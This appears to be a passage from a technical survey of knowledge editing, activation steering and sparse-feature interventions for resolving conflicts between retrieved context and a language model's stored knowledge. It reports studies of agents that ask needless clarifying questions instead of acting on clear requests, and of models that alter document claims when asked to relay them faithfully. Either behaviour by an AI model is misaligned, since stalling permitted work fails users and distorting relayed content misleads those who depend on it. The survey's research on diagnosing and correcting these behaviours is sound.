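Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by rewriting some of a model's weights. ROME, a widely used method, rewrites part of one feed-forward layer, for example to make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. Its designers chose the layer by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens until the model could no longer recall the fact, restored the clean activations in a few layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

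In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easiest to change in the layers where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

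These percentages somewhat exaggerate the point. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

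Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where a fact travels during a forward pass, but this doesn't establish where a change would be most effective. Tracing can still narrow the search, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens.

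### Random heads that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from a method for making models more truthful. It trains a probe on every attention head, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds to each head's output the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this worked much better at the chosen heads than at 16 random sets of 16 heads. By the usual standard, this shows that the model represents truthfulness in the chosen heads.

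Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of computing them from averages, using pairs of true and false answers to adjust what each selected head adds to the residual stream. They scored free-form replies for both truthfulness and informativeness. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as tuning attention weights in every layer, but it was often as good at random heads. They also trained edits at 24 randomly drawn heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits matched the full tuning, although none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

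The result of the random-site test therefore depends on the kind of edit. The original method uses the same activations to choose heads and to compute the vectors it adds, so it has little useful to add at a head with an inaccurate probe. Choosing the right heads helped this method but made little difference for a trained edit, which doesn't have this limitation. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be special in some narrower sense.

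Neither study involved conflicting sources. Their results are still relevant to the direction that Minder and colleagues trained at layer 16, because a trained direction should be compared with directions trained the same way at other layers rather than with an untrained random direction, which is much easier to outperform.

### The right site with the wrong training

Most language models generate text from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether causal tracing and editing also work on such models. They paired LLaDA with Llama-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream started from.

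In all four models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token and became much less effective at later tokens. This supports localisation, at least roughly. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits directly.

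However, choosing a good site did not guarantee that an edit would work. The table shows how often an edit made the model give the new answer, grouped by the answer's length. "Corrected" is a version of the edit that Park and Jo developed after diagnosing the problem.

| Tokens in new answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
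| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The original edit was trained only on inputs in which the whole answer was blank. But to write "Inter Miami", the model fills in one word and then predicts the other from a half-finished answer. In LLaDA, revealing a single correct token broke 33 to 53% of the edits that had worked when the whole answer was blank. The corrected method also trains on partly filled answers and edits the same site. An intervention has to work in every state the model passes through while it answers, which may also be why patches at the end of the prompt have so little effect on reasoning models.

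### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) give the most detailed recent evidence on both sides in *Human Interventions as Labels*. In their task, a user asks an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though only one is addressed to Sam. Of the thirteen models they considered, they studied five that made this mistake but sometimes acted directly. They deliberately kept the task small, with three items to choose from.

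Researchers trained a probe at the last prompt token to separate runs in which the model asked a question from runs in which it acted. They then set the activation's component along the probe's direction to a new value. On new requests, this turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions. The intervention worked best 55 to 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Intervening along random directions changed at most one decision in 74.

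The random control was weak because it hardly moved the state. It used a milder setting, the average value for runs that acted, and along a random direction that average is almost the same for both kinds of run. At the milder setting, the learned direction changed 12 to 20% of decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4. In Gemma, the probe's direction changed 9 of 76 decisions at that setting, while a direction derived from prompts with instructions to always ask or never ask changed all 76.

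Steering was still useful at run time. The researchers applied it only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask. In Qwen2.5-3B, failures on 200 requests fell from 86–95 to 16–24. However, the model also acted on slightly more of the requests that really were ambiguous, up from 5–8 in about 100 to 8–11.

They then tried to make the correction permanent by training small additions to the weights, either in the layers around the site or in all layers. In Qwen, training only the nearby layers passed every test in all three repeats, while training all layers made the model drop too many legitimate questions. The results were mostly reversed in the other four models, where training all layers passed nine of ten runs. Training only the nearby layers failed every run on Gemma, OLMo and Mistral-Nemo, and passed one of three on Phi-4. After this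 training, Gemma stopped asking questions altogether, even when the request was ambiguous.

Zavattari and colleagues had written down two rules for predicting which approach would win, one based on the site's depth and the other on how much its direction overlapped with the always-ask direction. Both rules failed. So in these models, knowing that steering works at a site is not a reliable way to choose which weights to train.

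### Steering with sparse features

Interventions on source use have also moved from single directions to the separate features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an activation. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, introduced a method called SPARE:

1. Collect states at the answer position from conflicts in which the model followed the context and from ones in which it used stored knowledge.
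2. Rank the features by how much information they give about which source won, and keep the best.
3. On a new prompt, remove the features linked to the unwanted source and add those linked to the wanted one.

To steer towards stored knowledge, let $z_i$ be a feature's current value, $c_i$ its average in runs that followed the context if it belongs to the context group, and $s_i$ its average in runs that used stored knowledge if it belongs to that group. Otherwise, $c_i$ and $s_i$ are zero. The amounts to remove and add are

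$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(s_i - z_i, 0).$$

If a context feature is at 3 and its average is 2, the method removes 2. If a stored-knowledge feature is at 1 and its average is 4, it adds 3. The autoencoder turns both sets of changes back into vectors, and a multiplier sets their strength.

In Llama-3-8B, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues edited layers 13 to 16 of 32, close to the layers where Minder and colleagues reversed the choice. On Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, steering towards the context raised context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%, and steering the other way raised stored answers from 26.6% to 47.5%. Contrastive decoding, which needs an extra forward pass without the passage, reached 65.7% and 33.7%. Putting worked examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt reached 73.4% and 43.7%, only about four points below steering in each direction. On a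 second dataset, MacNoise, steering towards the context had a much larger advantage over worked examples, reaching 92.2% compared with 51.8%.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that SPARE adds many features that contribute little, and that some single features worked better than the whole set. The paper's own method strengthens one feature at a time, records which others become more active, and keeps the features that many others activate, which leaves 8 to 15 per model. On prompts where the model had kept its stored answer, this method switched 72.8% of the answers about swapped names to the context in Llama-3-8B and 79.3% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 68.8% and 69.5% for SPARE.

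The methods differed more in their side effects. On passages that agreed with stored knowledge, accuracy stayed at 95 to 99% with the smaller sets of features but fell to between 77 and 95% with SPARE. SPARE also transferred badly to FaithEval, a set of longer passages written to support false answers. In the two Llama models, SPARE lowered the share of context answers from about 50% to between 11 and 22%, while the smaller sets raised it to around 60%. Even so, Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 38.2% to 33.0% with the features chosen on swapped names.

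Zhang and colleagues identified different key layers in two closely related models, layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and layer 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the two autoencoders came from different groups. In Gemma, adding the key feature's direction a few layers earlier worked about as well. Testing the features of 19 Gemma layers took almost four hours. The method also needs autoencoders for consecutive layers, which Zhang and colleagues could not find for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

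A feature that predicts a decision may have little effect on it. In Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues found ten features that together predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask a needless question. Setting those features to values typical of runs in which the model acted instead of asking changed 7 of 78 decisions.

### Amplifying what attention copies

Another approach skips the search for a layer. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, suppose that models often attend to the right words in the context but copy too weak a signal from them. Their method enlarges the *value vector* $v_i$, the information that a head copies from token $i$, according to the raw attention score $s_i$:

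$$\tilde v_i = \left[1 + \gamma \ln(1 + e^{s_i})\right] v_i.$$

With $\gamma = 0.04$, a token with a score of 0 gets a 2.8% boost, and one with a score of 5 gets a 20% boost. This affects the head's output in the same way as increasing the attention weights without rescaling them to sum to one, although the paper describes it as leaving the weights unchanged.

On the swapped-name passages, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 60.6% to 64.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.1% to 77.5% in Llama-3-70B. On proverbs that had to end unexpectedly, the larger model improved from 66.5% to 77.4%, while the smaller one gained only 1.4 percentage points. The method needs one forward pass per token and no training, but Zhao, Gao and colleagues compared it only with ordinary decoding. The reported scores also use the best boost setting from a sweep on the same swapped-name benchmark. At $\gamma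 = 0.12$, the smaller model fell to 52.1%, below its unmodified score.

Accuracy on questions with no relevant context stayed within 0.1 points of the original, so the method does little harm when there is nothing useful to amplify. These questions don't test what happens when a relevant passage is wrong.

### The interventions compared

The rows in this table use different measures of effect, so they are only loosely comparable. For a study of several models, the entry gives one model's result or the range across models.

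| Study | Site | Effect | Control | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotsinski and colleagues | One or two heads, Llama 3.1 8B | Stored answers 15% → 22% | Unmodified model | In GPT-2 small, varied with wording and subject |
| Li and colleagues, *Just Run Twice* | Up to 20 heads, Llama-3-8B | True answers 0.4% → 84.7% | Single run with the same heads, 73.7% | Heads chosen on capitals worked on five other relations |
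| Minder and colleagues | One direction, layer 16 of 32 | Paired accuracy 83% | Written instructions, 95% | 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | 20 image heads | Image answer recovered in 12–33% of losses | Better than random heads in eight of nine models | Better than random in five models on other pictures |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | One direction, layer 12 of 32 | System compliance 13% → 53% | Best separating direction, 16% | Tested only on the conflicts used to derive it |
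| Zhao, Devoto and colleagues | Sparse features, layers 13–16 of 32 | Context answers 43% → 78% | Prompt examples, 73% | Fell below the unmodified model on FaithEval |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 sparse features, layers 15–18 of 32 | Context answers 0.3% → 73% | SPARE, 69% | FaithEval 52% → 58% |
| Zhao, Gao and colleagues | Value vectors in attention | Context answers 61% → 65% | Ordinary decoding | Smaller gain in the 70B model |
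| Wang and Veitch | 16 heads, trained edit | About equal to full tuning | Random heads, often equal | Held-out questions of the same kind |
| Zavattari and colleagues | One direction, 55–81% depth | 72–100% of needless questions removed | Random directions, at most 1 in 74 | New requests in the same small task |

Most of the transfer tests stay within one kind of conflict. An effect on statements about capitals may not carry over to longer documents, as SPARE's failure on FaithEval suggests. Many of the controls are also easy to beat, such as random heads and untrained directions. Beating them shows that the change isn't just disruption, but not that the site is a better place to intervene than the alternatives.

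### Why a fixed push is not a gain in robustness

In most of the table's rows on source use, an answer counts as a success when it comes from the source the experimenter wanted. On the swapped-name benchmark, a model that scored 100% would repeat every error in the passages. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow its context, but not of whether it can cope with unreliable context.

Suppose a model gives its stored answer in 400 conflicts, exactly one source is right in each, and pushing the model towards the context flips 200 of these answers at random.

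| Context is right in | Correct before | Corrected | Spoiled | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of conflicts | 160 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 30% of conflicts | 280 | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The push gains 40 correct answers with the better documents and loses 80 with the worse ones. Half of the answers end up correct in both cases, because flipping half of them at random gives each answer an even chance of being correct. A stronger push only makes the gain or loss larger. If it flipped all 400 answers, the gain would be 80 and the loss 160.

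To help in both cases, the intervention has to flip more answers when the context is right than when it is wrong. If the context is right in 30% of conflicts, the flip rate in those conflicts has to be more than 2.3 times the rate in the others. None of the benchmark results above measures this ratio. Zhang and colleagues say they assume the retrieved evidence should be followed. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues can steer in either direction, but acknowledge that someone still has to decide which source to trust, and suggest using another model as a critic.

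*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) steers a model to use conflicting pieces of evidence more evenly, regardless of their position in the prompt. As a control, it steers the model towards the context in general. Questions about time require every dated piece of evidence, so the control already suited them and left little room for the balancing method to do better. Using the evidence evenly makes sense when the model has no reason to prefer one piece, but it doesn't identify which piece is reliable.

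### Flagging a conflict instead

A detector can flag the conflict so that something else checks it, such as a second search, a critic model or a person. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the 400 conflicts and the check picks the right source 90% of the time. Of the 320 flagged answers, 288 end up correct. The model keeps its stored answer in the 80 missed conflicts, which adds 32 correct answers when the context is usually right and 56 when it is usually wrong. The totals are 320 and 344, well above both the original and the steered results. This requires 320 checks, plus any on questions the detector flagged by mistake.

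Probes are better suited to flagging conflicts than to steering, because flagging doesn't require the experimenter to find a site that controls the output. A probe can also indicate when to steer, but not necessarily in which direction. Zavattari and colleagues could steer safely because a needless question is wrong by definition, but no similar rule determines whether a model should answer London or Paris when its sources conflict.

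*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes warnings to the model instead of pushing it towards one source. Separate encoders score how relevant and how factually consistent a passage is, and a third score estimates whether the model can answer unaided. A small trained module turns these scores into extra input vectors. On the researchers' own test set, the system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting. The rate at which misleading passages overrode the model fell by 29.3 percentage points. When 30% of the retrieved text was irrelevant, the system's exact-match accuracy fell by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 for prompting.

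The consistency score compares the passage with the question, which contains no claim for the passage to contradict, so the score may not measure a conflict with stored knowledge. Some of the benefit may come from training the model on good and bad passages.

Ye, Chen and colleagues also derive the overall error rate of any system that flags bad passages:

$$(1-\rho)\,[(1-\gamma)\varepsilon + \gamma\beta] + \rho\,[(1-\alpha)\beta + \alpha\zeta].$$

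Here $\rho$ is the share of passages that are bad, $\alpha$ the share of bad passages that the detector misses, and $\gamma$ the share of good passages that it flags by mistake. The model's error rates are $\varepsilon$ on unflagged good passages, $\zeta$ on missed bad ones and $\beta$ after a flag. Suppose $\rho=0.2$, $\alpha=0.15$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.8$. Without a detector, the model errs 20% of the time. Whether the detector helps depends on how well the model handles flagged questions. If $\beta=0.2$, the total error rate falls to 11%, but if $\beta=0.6$, it is 21%, slightly worse than without the detector.

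### Prompting and training as alternatives

Developers can also tell a model which source to use, which requires no access to its activations, but the results vary by model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that alter a document's claims when asked to relay them faithfully. Adding an explicit instruction to be faithful made 5 of 15 models worse, partly because it banned the separate disclaimers that had let some models restate a claim accurately. Steering one direction at layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. In Zavattari and colleagues' tests on Qwen, telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased how often an overseer had to step in, from 65–72 times to 66–82.

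Prompting did better in other tests. Written instructions beat steering in the model that Minder and colleagues had trained to follow them, and worked examples did nearly as well as SPARE on swapped names. *Two Views, Two Strengths*, a decoding method from 2026, lets a developer adjust the influence of the instruction and the passage separately. Training changes more of the model and can correct a behavior without probes or extra steps at run time, but it can also teach a cruder rule than intended, as when Gemma stopped asking questions altogether.

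Sometimes the cause of a mistake is outside the network. Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study another mistake, in which agents asked a question, received the answer and asked it again. This happened in 45 to 67% of episodes across three models. The software running the agent had left the agent's earlier question out of the prompt. When the researchers put it back, the mistake disappeared in both models they retested.
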